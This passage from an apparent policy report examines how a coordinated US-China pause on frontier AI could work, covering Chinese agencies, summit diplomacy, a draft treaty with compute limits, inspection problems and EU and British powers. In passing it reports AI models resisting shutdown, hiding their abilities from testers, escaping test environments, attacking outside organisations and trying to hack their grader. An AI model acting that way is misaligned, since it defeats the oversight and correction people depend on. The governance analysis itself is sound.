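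The government can also restrict AI developers' access to computing power. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, steers the construction of data centres, and state-owned grid companies supply their electricity. Other officials set the rules on foreign AI chips in state systems, and Beijing's restrictions on purchases delayed Nvidia's H200 chips for months after Washington had approved their export.

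China's crackdown on bitcoin mining in 2021 shows how well such an order works. Like frontier AI development, mining takes place in warehouses full of specialised chips. In April China had about 46% of the world's bitcoin mining, according to researchers at Cambridge University. The central government ordered a crackdown in May, provinces told power companies to cut miners off, and by July China's measured share was zero. In September it was back to about 22%, because many miners had gone underground.

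A frontier training run would be harder to hide than a typical secret cryptocurrency mine because it needs far more power in one place. Smaller experiments would be easier to conceal, and local officials who had paid for a data centre might not look very hard. Beijing also can't cut the power to chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, though it can threaten the company's managers at home.

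### Which agencies would have to act

Asia Society calls the Chinese system "fragmented by design" because Xi has divided AI policy among several senior leaders.

| Body | Its share of AI policy | What it could plausibly do in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Online content, algorithms, data security | Refuse to register new models |
| NDRC | Economic planning, data centres, chip supply | Stop new data centres |
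| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, technical standards | Set rules for existing computing centres |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding | Withdraw grants |
| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Intelligence, cybercrime, network security | Look for secret training |
| Ministry of Commerce | Trade and export controls | Punish foreign cheats |
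| Foreign ministry | Talks with other countries | Negotiate terms |
| People's Liberation Army | Military AI | Halt its own projects |

Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, helps oversee the CAC through a Party commission. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang covers economic planning and science. Both sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. The foreign ministry ranks well below them and can't give orders to other ministries, so an understanding between a foreign government and Chinese diplomats might not bind anyone.

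None of these bodies both specialises in judging how dangerous a frontier model is and has the authority to act on that judgement. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at a CAC technical centre, acknowledges in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. The United States isn't much better off, since its main testing body can't block a release either.

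This gap matters most for a pause that starts with a failed test, as *Coordinated Pausing* proposes, because no Chinese body's test result would oblige the country's labs to stop. It matters less if Xi decides to halt everything, since all these agencies would then be under the same order.

### The AI safety association

Other governments looking for a Chinese counterpart to their AI safety institutes usually find the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders presented it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, with support from Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University.

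CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. It doesn't test models itself, but some of its members do. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. Another, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make joint work with American officials awkward. Two more have direct government ties, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or the state's.

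CnAISDA can't order a lab to stop, but it could supply the scientists a pause would need, because several of its leading figures already work with foreign researchers on AI safety. Yao has signed international statements on "red lines" that AI should never cross. Chinese and Western researchers agreed on one of these lines in Beijing in March 2024, which was that AI should not copy itself without human approval.

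### Why Beijing might want a pause

China is behind in both models and compute, so it could gain if everyone paused. Chinese officials are unlikely to give this reason in public, because it would make an American president less willing to agree.

Chinese officials talk openly about losing control of AI. On 14 September 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a new version of its safety guidance, drafted under the CAC's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may no longer be able to predict or control how it develops. It gives examples of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into outside systems. It also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic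 risks. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, but it describes the danger in much the same terms as Amodei does.

The security services, which count for more in Beijing than diplomats do, seem worried too. The minister of state security has called for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI risks (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to that ministry, wrote in a May essay that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to an effective agreement (summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

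Beijing also wants a say in the rules for AI. In June, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). A pause negotiated between equals would give China that say, unlike one that American labs designed among themselves.

### Why it might refuse

A pause could lock in the American lead in AI. On 9 December 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was asked about a report that the CIA was helping American AI companies stay ahead of China. She accused the United States of trying to "seek absolute advantage and technological monopoly" and said China would defend its right to development (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026*, 2026). Beijing would see a pause that left the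 American chip controls in place as part of the same policy.

How much this matters depends on whether Beijing thinks it can win. Take the earlier game in which winning the race is worth 10, trailing is worth 2 and a joint pause is worth 3 to the follower. If China has a chance *w* of winning and the chance of catastrophe is *p*, racing is worth

(1 − p)(10w + 2(1 − w)) = (1 − p)(2 + 8w).

A pause worth *v* to China is better than racing when

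w < (v/(1 − p) − 2)/8.

With a freeze alone, *v* is 3. If the United States also sells China chips worth 1, *v* is 4.

| Chance of catastrophe | China prefers a freeze if its chance of winning is below | With chips added |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 28% |
| 20% | 22% | 38% |
| 40% | 38% | 58% |

With these invented payoffs, adding the chips at a 20% risk does as much to win China over as persuading it that the risk is 40%. A confident Beijing would refuse a plain freeze unless it thought AI was very dangerous. There is some reason to think it is confident. It turned away most of the H200s it could have bought, and *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Moonshot's Kimi K3 came to the best American models.

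Inspections are another obstacle. In the same answer on 9 December, Mao accused American intelligence agencies of stealing other countries' trade secrets, and a government that believes this will be reluctant to let American inspectors into its labs. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept being "folded passively" into reviews whose terms the United States had set alone. Inspectors who counted chips would also find hundreds of thousands of smuggled ones, so a deal would probably have to include an amnesty.

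AI is also central to China's growth plans. The Party's recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan call for the full rollout of "AI+", a programme to spread AI through the economy, according to Fudan University. TC260 likewise calls innovation the first task, even in a document about safety. These plans give China a reason to refuse a pause, though a weaker one than it may seem, because AI+ is mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and offices. Existing models could do a lot of that work during a pause on training. A pause on new data centres would hurt the programme more.

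### What Chinese officials have proposed

China announced its own plan for global AI governance, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. In July 2025 it published an action plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai in July 2026. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam were among the countries that signed its founding agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). None of those five has a frontier lab, so their membership does little to help bring about a pause.

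Xi has said several times that people must stay in control of AI, including in Shanghai in July and at the White House on 24 September. His White House speech, *习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞（全文）* (Xi, 2026), describes both countries as able to manage AI and responsible for doing so. In talks that day, he told Trump that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump was the one resisting curbs. The visit produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. But a government can call for human control while still developing AI as fast as it can.

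Beijing was less friendly about slowing down. Amodei's September essay asked for a slower pace but also for continued limits on chips for China, and it warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day, Guo said more calmly that a few countries or companies could hardly solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel (Shao and Wu, *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义*, 2026).

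Amodei's condition in December was easier for China to accept. He wanted the world to try for a verifiable pause that included China, although he thought the chances were very low, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the country would agree to a coordinated slowdown.

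Mao didn't say yes or no. She said it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and called for a global framework built through the UN and similar bodies (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026*, 2026). Guo had used almost the same phrases on 15 September. She was probably repeating an approved formula, so her answer is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks of Amodei's condition.

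### "The Chinese won't pause"

The public record doesn't establish that China would never join a pause, though opponents of a pause often say so. Neither Guo nor Mao ruled out a joint pause, and in September Beijing attacked a slowdown that came with chip controls against China. No American government has offered China a joint pause, and Mao was answering a journalist's question about a company executive's remark. The public record contains better evidence that the United States won't pause, because its treasury secretary has said so outright.

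The record doesn't show that China would join, either. The experts whose views aisafetychina collected in May are among the Chinese scholars most open to working with the United States, and none of them proposed a pause. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua, called even a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow steps such as joint exercises and shared testing methods. Xiao also notes that Beijing hasn't publicly set out an agenda for its talks with Washington. If Beijing badly wanted a pause, it would presumably have set out an agenda that included one.

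The claim that China would refuse to join a pause is a guess, and it can't be tested until an American president proposes one. The claim is probably right about a pause that would keep China behind the United States, maintain every chip control and send American inspectors to China. It is much less convincing about a deal that would give China access to better chips and an equal role in inspections.

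### Could Beijing go first?

China could stop on its own, but it would fall further behind for as long as Washington took to respond. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he believes that, he might treat a Chinese halt as a victory. The halt would remove the Americans' best argument for racing, but OpenAI and Google would still be racing each other. When the Soviet Union unilaterally stopped nuclear tests in 1985, the United States kept testing.

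Many Americans wouldn't believe a Chinese promise to pause. China has no evaluator that foreigners trust, and American officials remember that the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while secretly expanding its programme. Xi could sustain a pause longer than an American president, since he has no term limit and no shareholders, but nobody in China could hold him to his promise. His government kept its strict Covid controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them within a few weeks.

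China would give up much less by making a public conditional offer. Xi could say that China will stop training larger models on the day the United States does, and let inspectors from both countries check. China would lose nothing if Trump refused, and it would look like the responsible power. If he accepted, China would get a pause it had helped design. The offer would also test the claim by some American lab heads that they would stop if China did.

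China made a similar promise in 1964, when it pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated that pledge at the briefing where she was asked about a slowdown. The United States has never made the same pledge, and China's, which nobody can check, hasn't swayed it in sixty years. An offer on AI would therefore need to include steps that the United States could see.

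Releases of open-weight models would be a good thing for Beijing to pause. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, warns that users can strip out these models' safeguards and that developers can't fix every copy after release. If Beijing told its labs to stop publishing the parameters of new frontier models for six months, anyone could check online whether they had obeyed. Chinese labs could still train models, but China would lose some of the influence it gets from giving them away, which Xi has promoted as a Chinese strength.

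Nothing in Beijing's public statements suggests it is preparing to propose a pause. Its insistence on working through the UN also suggests it is not, since seeking approval from nearly 200 countries is a slow way to reach the US, whose agreement matters most. Beijing is more likely to join a pause than to start one, and an American offer that treated China as an equal would be the best way to test whether it would join.

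## How Washington and Beijing could start a pause together

President Trump could offer President Xi a joint pause without arranging a special meeting. By early December 2026 the two had met three times that year and intended to meet again within days. Their governments had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had publicly offered to stop any AI development.

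### The talks so far

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Joe Biden left office.

Biden and Xi got a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit on AI was easy to accept because, as far as anyone knows, neither leader planned to hand that decision to a machine or offered the other a way to check.

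Trump and Xi agreed to open a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had moved AI into more pragmatic strategic talks. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets the summit less favorably, saying Xi mainly wanted to extend the trade truce and gain time for China.

The details came in September, when Xi visited Washington. Trade negotiators from both sides had discussed AI a few days earlier, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI as the seventh result. The governments would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", meet again in November and open a communication channel for AI incidents. The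 White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) has nearly the same wording, except that it calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Almost two months later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

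On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also share methods for testing advanced models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could be useful, because both sides would have to trust a test for its failure to start a pause. But the dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

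Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, in which Xi calls for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and Xinhua's account mentions no guardrails. Since Trump spoke out against robust regulation the same day, it seems safest to assume that they agreed to nothing binding.

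Their next chance is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The September text records that each leader intends to attend the summit the other hosts, but it doesn't commit them to discussing AI there.

All this is a very long way from a pause. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not on what anyone would stop, when, or how the other side would know. The incident channel could still become part of a pause, because a scheme like *Coordinated Pausing* needs some way to tell other developers that a model has failed. If the channel had existed in July, Washington could have used it to tell Beijing about the breakout of OpenAI's models, but no lab in either country would have been obliged to stop work.

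### A treaty that someone has already written

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty that would go much further. The treaty is meant to prevent *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think learning to do so could take decades.

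The draft limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ | Forbidden |
| Anything smaller, but more than 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| 10²² or less | No approval needed |

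These limits are low. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 21 times the limit of 10²⁴ operations, and xAI trained Grok 4 with roughly 500 times the limit. Labs could keep selling the models they have, but they could hardly improve them. For a training run that needs approval, a lab would have to show inspectors all its training code and data and use only techniques from an approved list.

To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need

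10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 160 million seconds,

or about five years, to reach the limit for a new model. That is slow enough to discourage most people. But the same cluster would reach the lower limit on further training in about six months, so a small company could break that rule without inspectors noticing. The negotiators would probably need a smaller cluster size or a different rule for further training.

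The draft treaty would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, because better algorithms would weaken its limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for six years, a developer at the 10²⁴ limit could do what takes 3⁶, or 729, times as much compute today, which is more than xAI used for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope governments can enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

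This part of the plan would work less well now. Interviewing researchers won't reveal much if AI systems do the research, and by November 2026 Anthropic had concluded that AI was dramatically speeding up its own research. Scher and colleagues had already warned that once models could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how labs train new ones. The draft places few restrictions on existing models, so a version for 2027 would have to be more intrusive.

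### Who would run it, and how others would join

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips, check how their owners use them and keep the list of approved techniques. Its director-general could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

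Each council member could veto anything the technical body did. This would protect both powers from rules they dislike, but either could also block changes the pause needs. If algorithms improved despite the research ban, Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to lower the limits. They would also both have to agree to raise them, so either could prolong the freeze against the other's wishes, at least until the other withdrew.

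The two powers would use rewards and pressure to bring in other states. Members could get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Non-members couldn't get AI chips or the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues leave those steps vague, but the obvious ones include sabotage and air strikes. The threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out could start a war.

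Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as part of its territory. The draft's solution is modelled on nuclear diplomacy. Taiwan isn't a party to the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. Taiwan could accept AI inspections in the same way, without Beijing having to recognise it as a state.

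Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, hurt financial markets and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They don't think governments have the political will for it yet, so they also describe a staged version that starts with measures to build confidence and make each side's work more visible. The incident channel agreed in September would fit among the early stages.

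### Two smaller ways to begin

The investor Albert Wenger's proposal to cap new data centre capacity would require much less of both governments. Neither would have to decide which research is dangerous, and large construction sites are visible by satellite. The main difficulty would be deciding how much new capacity to allow.

Suppose each country may add two gigawatts a year. By the ratio OpenAI disclosed for its own data centres, one gigawatt powers about 900,000 H100-equivalents, so each country could add about 3.6 million in two years:

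| H100-equivalents | Now | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 million | 17.6 million |
| China | 2 million | 5.6 million |
| American advantage | 7 to 1 | About 3 to 1 |

An equal cap therefore favours China, provided it can get enough chips to fill its allowance. It probably couldn't make enough itself, since Huawei made at most about 800,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Washington could offer to sell it some of the remaining chips, which would give Beijing a reason to keep to the deal. A cap in proportion to what each country already has would preserve America's seven-to-one advantage, and Beijing would probably resent it, as Japan came to resent the battleship ratio of 1922. Under either cap, companies could get more computing power from the same electricity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, so development would slow but not stop.

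In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes that the two governments agree now on a list of warning signs. These include a rapid increase in the AI research that AI does on its own, cleverer attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and sudden jumps in a developer's use of compute. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards against it, labs would slow or pause specified kinds of work.

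This avoids an argument about how fast AI should move. Washington and Beijing could keep disagreeing about censorship and military AI as long as both feared losing control of their models. But some of the signs on Wagman's list have arguably already appeared. In July, for example, OpenAI's models tried to hack the system grading them. If the two governments adopted the list as it stands, they might have to pause development on the day they signed. They would be tempted to set each threshold just above what their own labs have already reached, and to raise it again if the talks drag on.

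A pause also needs to be enforceable. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. A similar list for AI could steer chip suppliers and cloud companies away from countries that ignored the warning signs. Neither superpower would want to be on it, but it would work well against a country that has to import its chips and much less well against the United States, which controls the supply.

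### From a private question to a joint halt

Either Washington or Beijing could try to move from the present talks to a pause in five steps, most of which could fail before any lab had stopped development.

A joint pause would probably begin with a private question. Bessent already handles the economic talks with China and worked on the incident channel, so he could ask whether Beijing would stop training larger models if the United States did. He has said publicly that the United States can't pause, but his known scepticism might make him a more convincing envoy. The question would have to reach someone close to Xi, because China's foreign ministry can't commit the other ministries. A leak could easily end the attempt at this stage, because Trump's critics would call it surrender and Beijing might deny any interest to avoid looking weak. Beijing might also suspect a trick, since the American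 rule on renting chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

If the answer was encouraging, the two sides would have to agree on what starts the pause. A date is simplest. A warning sign makes more sense if one of them doesn't think the danger is here yet, but tests make mistakes. Suppose 11 companies each test two models a year, and a test wrongly fails a harmless model 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

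1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%.

A trigger like that would halt the industry by mistake in two years out of three. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each failure would cut that chance to about 5% a year, but it would also make the trigger more likely to miss a real danger.

The trigger also raises a question of fairness. American labs are ahead, so their models will probably be the first to set off most alarms. If only the lab with the failed model had to stop, the pause would hold back American labs while Chinese labs caught up, and Washington wouldn't sign. If one alarm stopped both countries, Beijing might have to halt its labs because of an American model it had never seen. It would want to examine the evidence, which an American lab would regard as a trade secret and the National Security Agency might have classified.

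Next, each government would declare its data centres, with their locations, power supply and chips. Washington would struggle to tell whether China's list was complete. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling, China could have had from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it declared 1.7 million, an outsider with only those estimates couldn't tell whether it had left out more than a million or hardly any. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the training of Grok 4 in less than five months. It would draw around 110 megawatts, which is hard to conceal at one site but easier to conceal if spread across several.

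American intelligence agencies may know much more than Epoch AI does. Still, Beijing would have a good reason to lie without an amnesty for smuggled chips. Both militaries would object to listing their own sites because the list would help an enemy choose targets. The two sides could exchange encrypted lists and unlock them a few sites at a time, so neither would reveal everything before the other had shown good faith.

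The halt should be technically easy. Labs regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can stop a run and resume it later without losing much. The danger is that labs with months of warning would rush to train models before the halt, as the nuclear powers hurried to test weapons before their talks began in 1958. To prevent this, Washington and Beijing could announce the halt only days ahead, or forbid the release of any model whose training began after the talks did.

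The first halt would also have to be short, since a president would struggle to hold American labs to a long one without Congress. A 60-day trial would suit both countries too, because it limits how much the other could gain by cheating. If Chinese labs kept training in secret for the whole 60 days, they would gain about two months, which isn't enough to close the American lead of around four. If American labs cheated, China would fall another two months behind, which would hurt but wouldn't decide the race.

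A sixty-day trial would be too short for much safety research, but it would be useful for showing that both sides could stop and for giving inspectors time to start work. It would fail if either government used it to prepare for faster development afterward, for instance by designing the next model in detail while the chips sat idle. It could also fail if the two sides disagreed about what the pause covered. If labs in one country kept training existing models to improve them while labs in the other didn't, each government would accuse the other of cheating, and both might sincerely believe they had kept the agreement.

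Washington and Beijing would invite other countries only after that, because if they waited for everybody, the pause might never start. They would have some time, since Scher and colleagues guess that the next closest country would need a couple of years to catch up with a frozen frontier. After that, without wider membership, the two would be holding back their own labs for the benefit of a third country. But other governments may refuse to join an agreement in which two rivals have written the rules and hold the vetoes.

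### Are two countries enough?

The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute and nearly all the frontier labs. No other country could take the lead soon without American chips or equipment from close American partners. Scher and colleagues conclude that a determined coalition led by the two could persuade or stop everyone else. That seems right for starting a pause, but less so for keeping one going for ten years, because cheaper training will bring in countries that play little part today.

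Washington and Beijing don't trust each other, as sceptics point out, but an agreement needn't rest on trust. Wagman aims to make cheating risky and expensive enough that compliance is the sensible choice. Both sides would still need some faith in each other at the start, before the inspectors have seen anything, and this is the best reason to begin with a trial so short that a betrayal would do little damage.

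Domestic politics is the harder problem. Analysts already think Trump gained little from his three summits while Xi strengthened his position, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). An American president who froze the US lead over China in AI would face much harsher criticism, especially if share prices then fell. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new chip curbs and shifting politics in Washington could strain even the present truce. The AI Overwatch Act would also prevent a president from offering China Nvidia's best chips, the most attractive incentive available.

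Xi would also need a visible gain from a pause. An American president could give China an equal seat on whatever body ran it, and doing so would not require a new law on chips. Beijing may value that seat nearly as much as the chips.

Trump might be better placed to make such a deal than most presidents. Richard Nixon could visit Beijing in 1972 partly because his record made it hard to call him soft on communism, and few Republicans would accuse Trump of weakness towards China if he called a pause a victory. Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. So a pause may face less political opposition than it seems, at least if it is short and China visibly keeps to it.

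But Trump would have to want a pause. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An accident much worse than July's might change his mind, and it would help if officials had worked out the terms of a 60-day trial by then. Meanwhile, he could ask Xi in Miami whether China would stop if America did. If Xi said no, neither country would have given anything up.

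## The European Union, other states and the United Nations

Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI compute and almost none of the frontier labs. Many of their governments want more control over AI than Washington does. In September 2026, 20 countries called for stronger oversight at the UN General Assembly while the United States rejected regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Countries outside the United States and China can't halt the leading labs directly, so their influence depends on what they can refuse to buy, sell or host.

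### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, according to *Article 51* on the European Commission's website. OpenAI passed that threshold with GPT-4 in 2023, and xAI used about 50 times the threshold amount for Grok 4. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it, a power that will matter more as capable models take less compute to train.

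The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers must notify the Commission when they are developing such a model, even if they plan to publish its parameters. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires them to test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The rules apply to any company that makes a model available in the EU, wherever it is based.

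The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The EU had amended the Act a few days earlier, which caused some confusion about what was still in force. The amendments postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but didn't affect the Commission's powers over frontier models, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

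### What the Commission can do to a model

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, which the Commission's AI Office would normally use in this order:

1. It can demand documents about how a company built and tested a model.
2. It can evaluate the model itself, and ask for access to the source code.
3. It can tell the company to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

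A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet would be more than €9 billion. Alphabet spent about that much on capital investment every three weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of testing and attacked other organisations that summer. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently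 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

So the Commission may need about five months just to open an investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face, whereas an American commerce secretary got Fable withdrawn in one evening. The Commission is short of staff, with 34 people in the AI Office working on regulation and compliance in July and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission also prefers to talk to companies before using its powers.

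The European Commission can make a lab's promise to reduce a systemic risk legally binding, according to *Article 93* on its website. This less noticed power could be more useful for a pause. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each promised to hold back any model that failed a certain test, the Commission could turn those promises into duties backed by fines. The labs would also be less exposed to European antitrust law than if they had made a private pact. But they would have to volunteer, and Chinese labs probably wouldn't.

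### Why a European ban doesn't stop training

In spring 2023 Italy's privacy regulator got OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI made some changes to satisfy the regulator and carried on developing models in California. A European ban on a frontier model would probably also delay or prevent its release in Europe without stopping development elsewhere. The developer could use the chips that would have served Europeans to train its next model.

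The AI Act gives the Commission no clear power over training. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company deploys a model, which covers pretraining and the training that follows it. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) think this exemption also protects OpenAI and Anthropic, because their models escaped during tests. The Commission can reply that the Act also requires developers to reduce risks that stem from development. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, and no court has yet done so.

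It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a lab uses only internally. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that it often does, and that the exemption for models built purely for scientific research is narrow. If the Commission agreed, it could regulate some of the models that labs use to build their successors. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement also targets these models. The Act would still require some connection with Europe, such as staff in Dublin using the model, so a lab could avoid it by keeping its best internal models away from its European offices.

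The Commission has even less influence over DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are based in Hangzhou. The Act applies to models that a company gives away, but Europeans could still download copies from websites outside Europe. The Commission would also find it hard to collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe.

A ban would also be risky for Europe. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google in a separate case, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. European companies also depend on American models, and the June order against Anthropic cut them all off from Fable without any European decision. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared that dependence to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

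### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before and after release and probably knows more about them than any other public body outside the United States. The institute can warn ministers and the public about a dangerous model but has no power to block its release. Labs give it access voluntarily, so a lab that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

But Britain is the only country outside the United States and China where a leading lab has its headquarters. Google DeepMind is in London, and Parliament could order the company's British staff to stop training frontier models. It could do so quickly. In April 2025, Parliament passed a law in a single Saturday that let ministers keep the Chinese-owned blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running.

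Google could respond by moving the work to California, where it already has many researchers and can use its American data centres. Britain would lose one of its most valuable employers, and OpenAI would gain a few months on Google. Britain would do better to use the institute's knowledge in negotiations. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham seeks a G20 deal in 2027, the institute's staff could tell the other governments which tests are reliable enough to trigger a pause.

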